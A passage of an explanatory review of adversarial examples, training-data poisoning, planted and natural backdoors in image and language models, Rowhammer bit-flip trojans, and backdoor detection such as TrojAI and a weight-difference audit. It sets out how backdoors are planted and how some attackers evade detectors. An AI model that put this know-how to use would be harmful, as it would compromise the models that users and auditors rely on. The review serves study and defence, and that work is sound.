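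One detail does favour their explanation. Vulnerability dropped when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. Activating one feature in a pair pushes the other below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero. So vulnerability seems to depend on how features overlap as well as how many there are.

#### Tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on ordinary image collections, with a narrow layer inserted just before the class scores. They used the overlaps between the rows of the final weight matrix to predict an attack's side effects, such as a higher score for "ship" when the attack is from "truck" to "car". They compared these predictions with each perturbation's actual effects, excluding the source and target classes because including them would have inflated the agreement. The narrow layer in the middle column had one dimension for every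 five classes.

| Image collection | Correlation, narrow layer | Correlation, as many dimensions as classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The high correlations mean that a matrix fixed before the attack, with no reference to any image, predicts much of what the attack does. They describe the pattern of an attack and not how easily it succeeds, so this experiment doesn't show that squeezing a real classifier makes it easier to fool. The narrowest layer also reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images to 58.7%, compared with 89.3% for the widest. (With a ResNet-50, which kept more of its accuracy, overlap rose in the same way as the layer narrowed.)

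In the right-hand column, where the last layer has ten dimensions for ten classes, overlap in that layer predicts little, which is evidence against superposition explaining all adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 transformers with no narrow layer, and the correlation was 0.14 under the mildest weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Stronger weight decay made the network use fewer dimensions, and the correlation rose to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples but isn't necessary. Their measure covers only the class directions in the final layer, so overlap among features in earlier layers could still contribute.

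Gorton and Lewis studied those earlier layers in ResNet18 with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that reconstruct a layer's activations using a few features from a large learned set. If attacks exploit overlap, altered images should activate more features than clean ones. In ResNet18's last stage, projected gradient descent raised the number of active features to 2.8 times the clean level, but the one-step fast gradient sign method raised it by only 2%.

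Gorton and Lewis attribute the difference to the greater strength of the multi-step attack. The autoencoder may also have needed extra features because the attacked activations were unlike those it had learned to reconstruct. More features become active during a strong attack, but this is only a correlation. Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they couldn't run the causal test there.

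### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training, unlike an attack, changes the learned representation because the defender retrains the network. Even a clean photograph will then generally produce different activations.

Gorton and Lewis retrained their small networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. The retrained networks stored fewer features per hidden unit than ordinary ones trained on equally sparse data. In one example, the average overlap between different features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. The retrained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so adversarial training probably also improved robustness in some other way.

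For real networks, Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet18 models that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths, along with one that had no adversarial training. With the same number of features allowed, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust models more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, and say they know of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that the more robust models' representations contain less information, which would also make them easier to reconstruct, whether or not their features overlapped.

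This is causal evidence that adversarial training changes the representation, since the models differed in their training. It doesn't establish that superposition made the original models vulnerable. Adversarial training changes many properties of a network at once, and the reduction in superposition could be a side effect of whichever change provides the robustness.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes the network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less need for overlap. Elimadi used the same design of 100 features and 20 hidden units but decided in advance which features would be fragile. The experiment multiplied the values of 30 "robust" features by 6 and those of 70 "non-robust" features by 0.2.

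At each of four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained network dropped all 70 non-robust features and no others. At two of those levels, the ordinarily trained network dropped no features, so the adversarial training must have been responsible.

The match is perfect partly because the experiment makes it easy. A robust feature has values 30 times as large as a non-robust one, so the same proportional error adds 900 times as much to the network's loss. The attack could also move the input by a tenth of the average input length, which works out to about 0.9 or more from Elimadi's settings. A non-robust feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attack could overwhelm any of the 70 non-robust features, and a network that has to withstand it gains little by storing them.

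Elimadi also restricted the main comparison to levels of sparsity at which adversarial training consistently dropped more features. The network reconstructs its inputs rather than labeling them, so "non-robust" here means faint and easily overwhelmed, which only approximates Ilyas and colleagues' definition. Elimadi acknowledges the approximation, notes that the networks can be sensitive to the ratio between the two multipliers, and leaves tests on real networks to future work.

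## Experiments in which the classifier is changed

Some researchers change the classifier by poisoning its training data or altering its stored weights, then measure which inputs it gets wrong. Comparing these attacks with ordinary adversarial examples requires testing both the original and the changed classifier on a clean input and an altered input, which gives four results. If the training data was poisoned from the start, the "original" is the network that training on unpoisoned data would have produced. Each type of attack depends on an error in a different one of these four results.

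| | Clean input | Altered input |
|---|---|---|
| **Original classifier** | Correct label | An ordinary adversarial example causes an error |
| **Altered classifier** | Targeted poisoning causes an error | A planted backdoor causes an error |

When an altered classifier mislabels an altered input, the error could come from the change to the classifier, the change to the input, or both together. An adversarial example may still work after a small change to the weights, and a poisoned classifier may still mislabel its target image after someone smudges it. An investigator who has only a suspect model and a suspicious image can observe only this combination.

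Correct labels in the other three cells help identify the cause of the error. If the original classifier labels the clean input correctly, the error comes from altering the classifier, the input or both. If it also labels the altered input correctly, altering the input is not enough to cause the error, which rules out an ordinary adversarial example. If the altered classifier labels the clean input correctly, the new weights are not enough to cause the error, which rules out poisoning aimed at that input. An error that appears only when someone has altered both the classifier and the input is characteristic of a backdoor.

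Even the four-input classifier can have a backdoor. Its weights are *w* = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), and the input *x* = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4) scores 0.15. One of the weight changes described earlier, Δ*w* = (0.2, −0.5, 0, 0.2), left the scores of *x* and a second clean input exactly as they were. After making this change, an attacker can use τ = (0, 0.4, 0.4, 0) as a trigger. The score of the triggered input is

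$$(w+\Delta w)\cdot(x+\tau) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\tau + \Delta w\cdot x + \Delta w\cdot\tau .$$

Here *w*·τ, the trigger's effect on the original classifier, and Δ*w*·*x*, the effect of the new weights on the clean input, are both zero. The term Δ*w*·τ is −0.2, and it appears only when the attacker has changed both the weights and the input. It lowers the score of *x* from 0.15 to −0.05, and the same trigger lowers the second input's score from 0.10 to −0.10. An ordinary adversarial example causes misclassification through *w*·τ, while targeted poisoning does so through Δ*w*·*x*, as the rank-one change did.

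### Poisoning that leaves the test image alone

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack meant to make a network mislabel one particular test image that the attacker can't alter. The paper gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. She can't edit the competitor's messages, but she can send her own to people whose mail becomes training data.

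For images, the attacker picks a target *t*, such as a photograph of a fish, and a base image *b* from the class she wants the network to assign, such as a dog. She then computes a poison image

$$p = \arg\min_{x}\; \|\phi(x)-\phi(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2 ,$$

where φ gives the activations of the last hidden layer and β controls how closely the poison must resemble the base. This is almost the same search that Sabour and colleagues used to match one image's activations to another's. The result looks like a dog but produces nearly the activations of the fish. A person checking the training data would label it "dog", which is correct. When the network learns to call it a dog, the fish, whose activations are nearby, tends to get the same label.

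Shafahi and colleagues first tried this on Inception v3, which they adapted to tell dogs from fish by retraining only its last layer. The training set had 900 photographs of each animal and one poison image. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target, and the retrained network mislabelled the target every time, with a median confidence of 99.6%. Accuracy on the whole test set, which was 99.5% without the poison, fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points and never by more than 0.4. At 99.5% accuracy, an unpoisoned network would probably have mislabelled five or six of the 1,099 targets anyway, so the poison caused nearly all of the errors, but perhaps not every one.

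The conditions favoured the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 images, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the attack's perfect score to this and say that such a score is not generally possible. Adding one correctly labelled picture changed the classifier substantially, rotating the last layer's decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees.

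A single poison image failed in a test that retrained every layer of a small version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10, starting from pretrained weights. The target was an image of an airplane, and the poison was a perturbed image of a frog. During retraining, the early layers changed so that the poison's activations moved back among those of ordinary frogs, while the target's activations stayed among those of other airplanes.

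To prevent this separation, Shafahi and colleagues made about 50 poison images from different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each. With 50 poisons, the network classified a target bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. In a similar test with airplanes and frogs, the attack succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and on 70% of the airplanes that the original network classified with the least confidence. The last layer's boundary moved by only fractions of a degree. The earlier layers changed instead, and gave the target activations like those of the wrong class. Someone who compared only the last layer with a reference copy could therefore miss the change.

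### The poison is an adversarial example too

Attackers make a poison image the same way they make an adversarial example, by using gradient descent to perturb an image's pixels while the network stays fixed. The poison image is an adversarial example for the original network, which labels it "airplane" although it looks like a frog. After retraining, the network labels the poison image correctly and misclassifies the target image instead.

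| | Poison image (a perturbed frog) | Target image (an untouched airplane) |
|---|---|---|
| Network before retraining | "Airplane", wrong | "Airplane", correct |
| Network after a successful attack | "Frog", correct | "Frog", wrong |

The attacker wants the unmodified airplane image to be misclassified, and only the retrained network misclassifies it. The perturbed frog image fools the original network, but this matters only because retraining on that image changes the network.

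Shafahi and colleagues compare training on poison images to adversarial training. Training on the perturbed frog with its correct label makes the network harder to fool with similarly perturbed frogs, but as a side effect, the network misclassifies the airplane.

*A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) distinguishes adversarial inputs from poisoned models by what the attacker changes. To make an adversarial input, the attacker changes the input from *x*<sub>∘</sub> to *x*<sub>∗</sub> and leaves the parameters at θ<sub>∘</sub>. To poison a model, she changes the parameters from θ<sub>∘</sub> to θ<sub>∗</sub>, often within limits that protect other inputs. The paper classifies Poison Frogs as model poisoning, even though the attacker directly alters only pixels. This seems right, since training on the altered images changes the victim's weights before the error occurs.

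### Planting a backdoor during training

In targeted poisoning, the attacker usually has to choose in advance which image will be misclassified. A backdoor lets her cause errors on many images later by adding a trigger to them. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied the case where a customer pays someone else to train a network and then checks its accuracy on held-out images. The dishonest trainer copies some of the training images, adds the trigger and a wrong label to each copy, trains on the originals and copies together, and returns the weights.

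Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits and used one bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They trained a network for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. On clean digits, these networks' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on clean digits, which got 0.5% wrong. The networks failed to give the attacker's chosen label to at most 0.09% of digits with the trigger. Gu and colleagues don't report how the network trained only on clean digits handled digits with the bright pixel.

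Their experiment on US traffic signs gives an average accuracy for each of the four cells. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the attacker wanted the classifier to give a sign carrying it any label but the correct one.

| | Clean sign | Sign with the yellow square |
|---|---|---|
| Honest network | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| Backdoored network | 86.4% | 1.3% |

The square alone lowered the honest network's accuracy by 8 points, and the new weights alone lowered accuracy on clean signs by 3.6 points. If the two effects had added up, the backdoored network would have correctly labelled 78.4% of signs with the square. It correctly labelled 1.3%, so the other 77 points come from combining the square with the new weights. The separate effects are small here rather than exactly zero, as they were in the four-input example, so the diagnosis depends on the size of this 77-point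 gap.

In a targeted version of the attack, the backdoored networks labelled 90.3% to 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed limit signs, depending on the trigger (the yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower). Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the photograph as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

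A stop sign with a sticker on it is also one of the best-known ordinary adversarial examples. Gu and colleagues explain that an earlier sticker attack targeted a network that had not been tampered with, so its designers had to compute a pattern that fooled it. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose almost any sticker and train the network to respond to it.

Three groups of units in the last convolutional layer of the traffic sign network became active only when the trigger was present, while the other units behaved much as before. The network had learned a new feature during the tampered training, whereas an ordinary attack can use only what a network learned from normal training.

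That feature remained after a benign change to the weights. Gu and colleagues simulated a user who downloads the US network, keeps its convolutional layers, and retrains the remaining layers on clean images of Swedish signs.

| | Clean Swedish sign | Swedish sign with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted from the honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Adapted from the backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |

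The backdoor was much weaker after retraining, but the backdoored network was more accurate than the other network on clean signs, so a user comparing them on those signs would have picked it. In another version, the attackers multiplied the weights leading into the trigger units by 20 before releasing the US network. Accuracy then fell to 45.1% on Swedish signs with the trigger and to 68.3% on clean ones.

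### Flipping bits in stored weights

An attacker can also leave training untouched and change the finished network using Rowhammer, the memory disturbance described earlier. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor by flipping a single bit in a weight of a 32-bit network. Across four image collections, their attack, OneFlip, succeeded on 99.6% of triggered images on average and reduced accuracy on clean images by 0.06%.

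They also tested the flipped bit and the trigger separately. The figures below are the percentages of CIFAR-10 test images that a ResNet-18 assigned to the attacker's chosen class. A tenth of the images belong to that class, so an accurate network should assign about 10% of clean images to it.

| | No trigger | Trigger added |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | About 10% expected | 14.3% |
| One bit flipped | 10.2% | 99.96% |

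The flipped bit enlarges a weight in the last layer, and the trigger enlarges the activation of the unit which that weight multiplies. Their product is added to the score of the attacker's class. A weight of 1.5 and an activation of 10 add 15 to the score, which is usually enough to decide the label. Most clean images produce only a small activation in that unit, so they add little. This is the Δ*w*·τ term again. Li and colleagues compute the trigger by gradient descent on the image with the weights frozen, so this half of their attack works much like an ordinary adversarial attack aimed at an internal unit.

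This trigger had little success on the original weights, but other added patterns could fool the original networks. A universal perturbation, optimised for those networks using the same number of clean images, produced the attacker's label on 28.5% to 56.3% of images on average, depending on the network. The success figures for OneFlip also cover only bits that the attackers had screened beforehand. They kept a bit only if flipping it lowered accuracy by at most 0.1% and the attack worked on every image in their own sample.

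#### When the trigger works on its own

*ROBBIN* spreads the change over more bits and accounts for the unintended flips that a given memory chip produces. On CIFAR-10, it flipped 70 to 86 bits in an 8-bit ResNet-20 and 201 to 434 in an 8-bit VGG-16, with an attack success rate of about 90%. Clean accuracy fell from 90.7% to an average of 85.4% for the ResNet-20, and from 93.6% to about 91.4% for the VGG-16.

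The trigger was a 10-by-10-pixel patch on images 32 pixels wide, and it produced much of the effect without any change to the weights.

| ResNet-20 | Trigger on original weights | Trigger on altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 62% | 95% |
| 32-bit weights | 49% | 90% |

An attack success of 95% therefore overstates what the flipped bits contributed, which was 33 points. This is the case, raised earlier, in which a reference copy can mislead, because the untouched 8-bit network makes the same error on most triggered images. (A pattern that acts like a trigger on an untampered model is called a natural backdoor.)

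*ROBBIN* also tests OneFlip on three memory chips. On the worst chip, OneFlip's success rate against the ResNet-20 was 66.7%, and clean accuracy dropped to 64.2%, because the memory flipped other bits as well as the intended one. This comparison comes from a paper on a competing attack, but it suggests that the 0.06% loss applies only when the hardware flips just the chosen bit.

#### Weights in shared memory

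*BridgeHammer* applies the same backdoor method on a computer whose main processor and graphics processor share memory. Faults induced from the main processor changed the weights that the graphics processor later used. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, and its bit counts include unintended flips.

| Network | Bits flipped | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
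| ResNet-20, 8-bit | 70 | 90.5% | 82.8% | 89.7% |
| VGG-16, 8-bit | 319 | 92.0% | 91.5% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit | 1,513 | 90.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20, 32-bit | 359 | 91.3% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| VGG-16, 32-bit | 496 | 93.3% | 85.9% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50, 32-bit | 1,701 | 96.1% | 85.1% | 88.7% |

These attack success figures are for the altered weights only. Without figures for the same triggers on the original weights, it isn't clear how much of the success comes from the flipped bits.

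The accuracy losses range from 0.5 to 11 points, so a user who knew the original accuracy would notice most of these backdoors. Someone who required only 80% accuracy would accept all six. A more direct check is to compute a checksum of the weights in memory just before the network starts running. In the *BridgeHammer* prototype, this took between 2.4 and 206 milliseconds for the 8-bit networks. Reloading the model from disk restores the original weights, as *ROBBIN* notes for its own attack.

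### Why unchanged accuracy is weak evidence

Some altered classifiers can be detected because they lose accuracy on clean inputs. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) reversed the signs of two weights in a ResNet-50 by flipping one bit in each, which reduced its accuracy on ImageNet by 99.8%. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) reduced ten models to the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, and half of the successful runs on each model needed no more than 24 flips. In both papers the attacker aims to ruin the model, and so has no reason to preserve its accuracy on clean inputs.

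The number of flipped bits poorly predicts the loss of accuracy. Flipping two bits destroyed the accuracy of Galil and colleagues' ResNet-50, whereas flipping 319 lowered the accuracy of *BridgeHammer*'s 8-bit VGG-16 by half a point. Which bits change matters more. When Abumandour and colleagues flipped one random bit in an 8-bit ResNet18, the median loss of accuracy was 75 points if the bit belonged to one of the few values stored at higher precision, and zero if it belonged to the 8-bit weights. In the six convolutional networks they studied, the 8-bit values account for between 90.3% and 99.8% of all parameter bits. Most random faults would therefore change the classifier without visibly affecting its accuracy.

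An attacker who does try can do better than chance. The one-bit attack in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* succeeded 98.9% of the time on networks with low-precision weights, with an average accuracy loss of 0.0%. Even OneFlip's average loss of 0.06% amounts to only about six images in a test set of 10,000, where the sampling error for a network that is right about 90% of the time is about 0.3 percentage points, or 30 images. A user could not detect such a loss without a copy of the original network to test on the same images.

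Clean accuracy is also a poor test for a backdoor, because it is measured on inputs without the trigger and attackers try to preserve it. The dishonest trainer in *BadNets* has to meet the customer's accuracy target or the customer will reject the model, and the attackers in OneFlip and *ROBBIN* discard changes that lower accuracy too much.

Targeted poisoning often causes an error on only one clean input. In the dog and fish experiment, one error among 1,099 test images lowers accuracy by 0.09 percentage points. A tester would see that loss only if the test set contained the target.

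Average accuracy can also hide changes that the test measured. One of Gu and colleagues' traffic sign networks, whose trigger was a picture of a bomb, had an average clean accuracy of 87.1%, compared with 90.0% for the honest network. On speed limit signs, its accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 88.3% for the honest network. A digit network that they trained to raise every triggered digit by one had a slightly lower clean error than the honest network, 0.48% instead of 0.50%, but it made more mistakes on clean 1s and fewer on clean 9s. Comparing the two digit networks' answers image by image would show that they were different classifiers. It would not show that either had a backdoor, because honest retraining can also change a few answers.

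## Examining a classifier of unknown history

In those experiments, researchers could compare the altered classifier with the original or with a similar one they trained. Someone who downloads a classifier from the internet often has nothing to compare it with. Suppose she finds that a patch the size of a postage stamp makes it label almost any photograph "dog", and no record of its training survives. An attacker may have planted the weakness, or ordinary training may have produced it.

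Whether a backdoor is planted or natural affects what the examiner should do next. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) argue that nobody should use a model with a planted backdoor, but that people can keep using one with a natural backdoor if they know about it and take precautions.

### Searching for a trigger

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can search for one. A patch trigger consists of a pattern δ and a mask *m*, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. Adding the trigger to an image *x* gives

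$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta ,$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. For each label *t*, the auditor looks for a small trigger that sends many clean images to *t*. In outline, she solves

$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\; \sum_{x} L(\theta, x', t) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1 .$$

The first term pushes every image in her sample towards *t*, the second keeps the mask small, and λ sets the balance between them. If a tiny patch is enough to move the images to one of the labels, she suspects a backdoor. Two well-known scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, rely on this reasoning because attackers usually keep triggers small to avoid notice.

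The search is an adversarial attack on a fixed network, and its result is much like a universal perturbation. A successful search shows that the classifier has the weakness now, but not how it got there.

Liu and colleagues downloaded an ImageNet classifier that they regarded as clean and found a 25-by-25-pixel patch that made it label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, another small bird. When enlarged, the patch resembles a junco's eyes and beak. The classifier had learned what juncos look like, and the search found part of what it had learned.

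More systematic evidence comes from TrojAI, a research programme that started in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Its organisers trained large sets of models, planted backdoors in some, and asked competing teams to identify them. In the second round, the models classified artificial traffic signs. One clean model had two classes of blue octagon that differed only in the small symbol at the centre. ABS found a patch that made the model classify the first sign as the second, and the patch looked like the second sign's symbol. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse wrongly reported the model as backdoored.

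The polygon triggers that the organisers planted in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner that searches only for small patches will miss some of them. But searching for larger triggers causes more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues let ABS search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged over 400 of the round's 552 clean models.

Liu and colleagues write that up to 40% of those 552 models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. This is an estimate of how many clean models contain a pattern that could mislead a scanner. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, gives much lower figures for a different measure, the share of clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors got wrong. That share was 2 out of 72 in the second round's test set and ranged from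 1% to 14% over the first twelve rounds.

Liu and colleagues propose EX-RAY, a method meant to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. Given a trigger that turns class V into class T, EX-RAY picks a layer near the end of the network. It then finds the smallest set of units whose activations, when swapped between images of V and images of T, also swap the labels. These units carry the difference between the two classes. EX-RAY does the same for images of V with and without the trigger. If the two sets of units largely overlap, the trigger uses the ordinary differences between the classes, and EX-RAY classifies it as natural.

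In three TrojAI rounds, this method removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms but increased the number of planted backdoors that ABS missed by up to 30%. It assumes that a planted trigger is largely unrelated to the features that distinguish the classes, so it would presumably miss a backdoor triggered by one of those features, such as a junco's beak.

### Natural backdoors in published models

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for natural counterparts to 20 kinds of planted backdoor from the literature. They searched 56 models from public sources, such as the official PyTorch site, and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners, built for planted backdoors, found at most 65.

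One of the 315 was a patch covering 0.9% of the image, about 22 by 22 pixels. It made a standard VGG16 classifier give the same label to 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The planted patch that Tao and colleagues show for comparison was five times as large. In a model that classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, adding the word "tomatoes" could change the label of 90% of the test reviews.

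Tao and colleagues attribute the backdoors their scans found mainly to the composition of the training data, and to a lesser extent to network design and training procedure. They infer from the models' source that the models were "normally trained". This is reasonable, since it's hard to believe that somebody planted several backdoors in each of the most widely used public classifiers, but the scans provided no evidence for it.

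A planted trigger might still be detectable because it works better than a natural one. To test this, the TrojAI evaluators optimised small patches, covering 5% to 15% of a traffic sign, against both clean and backdoored models. On backdoored models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. Excluding those cases, Reese and colleagues found that no patch of this size succeeded more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked. They conclude that the planted triggers were effectively a different class of attack.

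That threshold doesn't carry over to other models. The natural patch on VGG16 worked on 93.82% of images, so the threshold would misclassify it as a planted trigger. An attacker can also plant a trigger that works only some of the time.

### Why the data alone cannot settle it

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than poor scanners. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on these images was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Each altered image showed a cat in a hat with the label "cat", and could plausibly appear in an ordinary collection of photographs.

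Their second example used an ordinary ImageNet classifier trained on unaltered data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph changed the classifier's output to "tennis ball", because of the kind of pictures that class contains. They say this would count as a backdoor attack by most definitions. They conclude that without assumptions about the data, a trigger is just another feature, and a detector has no basis for flagging the hat but not the tennis ball.

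Suppose two people have identical training sets full of cats in hats, one because an attacker pasted the hats in and the other because a photographer liked to dress up cats. If both run the same code with the same random numbers, they get exactly the same weights. Examining the weights could not reveal which classifier an attacker had influenced, because "planted" describes a model's history, and different histories can produce the same model.

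Detection still works in many cases, but only because each method relies on an assumption about attackers or clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by these assumptions.

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean training images produce clearly different activations | The attacker designs the poison so that the activations mix |
| The trigger is small or has a particular shape | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
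| Poisoned images don't help the model classify clean ones | The poisoned images have correct labels |
| The features a model needs appear in more images than an attacker could poison | Accuracy depends on rare features, as it often does in real data |

### How well the TrojAI detectors did

TrojAI's final report gives most results as an AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The team led by Purdue University used trigger search and scored between 0.90 and 1.00 in each of the twelve rounds that Reese and colleagues list for it. Another team's trigger search scored as low as 0.61.

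The other main approach uses only the weights. A team collects many models known to be clean or backdoored and trains a second classifier on their weights to tell the two kinds apart. One simple linear version scored between 0.89 and 1.00 in five of six rounds. In the sixth, which mixed several data sets and network designs, it scored 0.52, no better than guessing, while the best other detector scored 0.93.

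Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, so a weight detector can't assume that a given position in the list of weights means the same thing in both. Sorting each layer's weights by value removes the effect of this ordering. For networks trained from scratch on handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. For ResNets fine-tuned from a pretrained model, whose units were presumably still in the same order, it discarded useful information and lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80. Subtracting a reference model's weights first also helped in some rounds, for example raising the score from 0.90 to 0.97 on question-answering models.

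A weight detector gives the auditor a probability that a model has a backdoor, but no trigger to test. How reliable that probability is depends on how common backdoors are. In TrojAI's second round, half of the models had one. Suppose instead that an auditor checks 1,000 downloaded models, of which 10 have backdoors. A detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would give her 9 correct warnings and 99 false ones.

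Ordinary training choices can also make a clean classifier look suspicious. In several rounds, the clean models that most detectors misclassified tended to have had stronger adversarial training than other clean models. In one round, half of these misclassified models came from one of the eleven training sets. Reese and colleagues caution that these patterns didn't appear in every round and that they haven't established a cause.

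The detectors' best results were on language models, where four teams reached an AUC of 1.00 in the same round. To enter that round's test set, a backdoored model's triggers had to work more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later tried those four detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less often. Performance varied widely, and in the worst case it fell to about the level of guessing. (In an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers made much less difference, with a median drop in AUC of under 0.05.)

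This helps explain why the same document contains both perfect scores and the claim that traditional detection methods are "obsolete" for today's large language models. The perfect scores come from a narrow test. In the models the Purdue-led team describes from that round, the triggers were random sentences of 5 to 20 words. Reese and colleagues worry about triggers such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, which a search through possible wordings is unlikely to find.

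### Reading the difference from a trusted model

A more specific audit is possible when the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public one. Khilar (2026) proposes an audit that doesn't require running the suspect model in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. The work is a single-author preprint on small language models, so its results need confirmation.

Khilar trained models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The backdoored ones agree with the wrong answer if the prompt begins with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The auditor has the public base model and a handful of clean fine-tunes of it, one of which serves as the reference. For one weight matrix, let Δ*W* be the suspect's weights minus the reference's, and let *x*<sub>*k*</sub> be what arrives at that matrix when the base model reads token *k*. The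 statistic is

$$\sigma(k) = \|\Delta W\,x_k\| , \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)} .$$

The first quantity measures how much fine-tuning changed the network's response to token *k*, and is related to the Δ*w*·*x* term in the four-input classifier. This score is nearly useless on its own, because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to change the response to the same tokens. Even for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore converts each token's score to a *z*-score, using the token's mean μ(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*) over pairs of clean fine-tunes. The method repeats this at several places in the early layers, keeps each token's highest *z*, and returns the top token that is alphabetic and at least three letters long.

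For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" out of a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. With its rules fixed in advance, it returned part of the trigger for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, on two kinds of model. The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but had honest answers, so noticing that some phrase was special wasn't enough to identify the trigger.

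Khilar then tested the method against three attackers. The method still found 12 of 14 triggers when the attacker left the first six layers untrained, but the other two attackers defeated it.

| Attacker | Triggers found | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Trains only the layers above the scanned ones and fills the rest with random noise | 0 of 8 | None, it still works every time |
| Does the same with changes copied from a clean fine-tune | 0 of 8 | Destroyed in 4 of 8 models |
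| Adds a penalty on the trigger's own score during training | 0 of 2 at each of four strengths | None |

The first two rows are versions of one attack, and the noise version has no downside for the attacker. The penalty in the third row uses only the public base model and the published formula. In each of the eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first at one or more individual places, so an auditor who checked the top candidate at each place would have seen it. Khilar doesn't offer this check as a defence, because nobody has measured how many false alarms it would cause.

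The statistic also doesn't show where the backdoor is. When Khilar reset all the scanned weights to their values in the base model, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The method detects traces in these weights that accompany the backdoor but don't make it work. In one model, later clean training had completely destroyed the backdoor, and the method still returned the trigger.

A trace that outlasts the backdoor is a defect for an auditor who wants to predict what a model will do, but it could be quite useful to one who wants to know what happened to the model. It would be evidence that somebody trained the model to treat a phrase specially, though not that they meant harm. A company that fine-tunes a model to react to a harmless command word might well leave the same trace.

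The models in the main tests had at most half a billion parameters, all the experiments used one artificial task, and the token embeddings stayed fixed throughout. The attacks in the table were run on only one or two training runs per design. Khilar calls the behaviour at larger scale the most important open question, and cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Any comparison of this kind can also miss a backdoor that was already in the base model, because such a backdoor largely cancels out of Δ*W*.

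### Backdoors that hide behind cryptography

Khilar's attackers evaded one statistic, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some classifiers an attacker can evade every efficient test, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In the paper's example, a bank pays another firm to train a loan classifier. The firm could then sell applicants a service that changes the last few digits of the requested amount so that the bank always approves the loan.

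#### A signature check inside the classifier

The first construction uses a digital signature scheme. Whoever holds the secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one in a feasible amount of time. The dishonest trainer treats part of the input as a message *m* and the rest, such as the low-order digits, as a possible signature σ. She adds a signature check to an honest classifier *h*, whose labels are +1 and −1:

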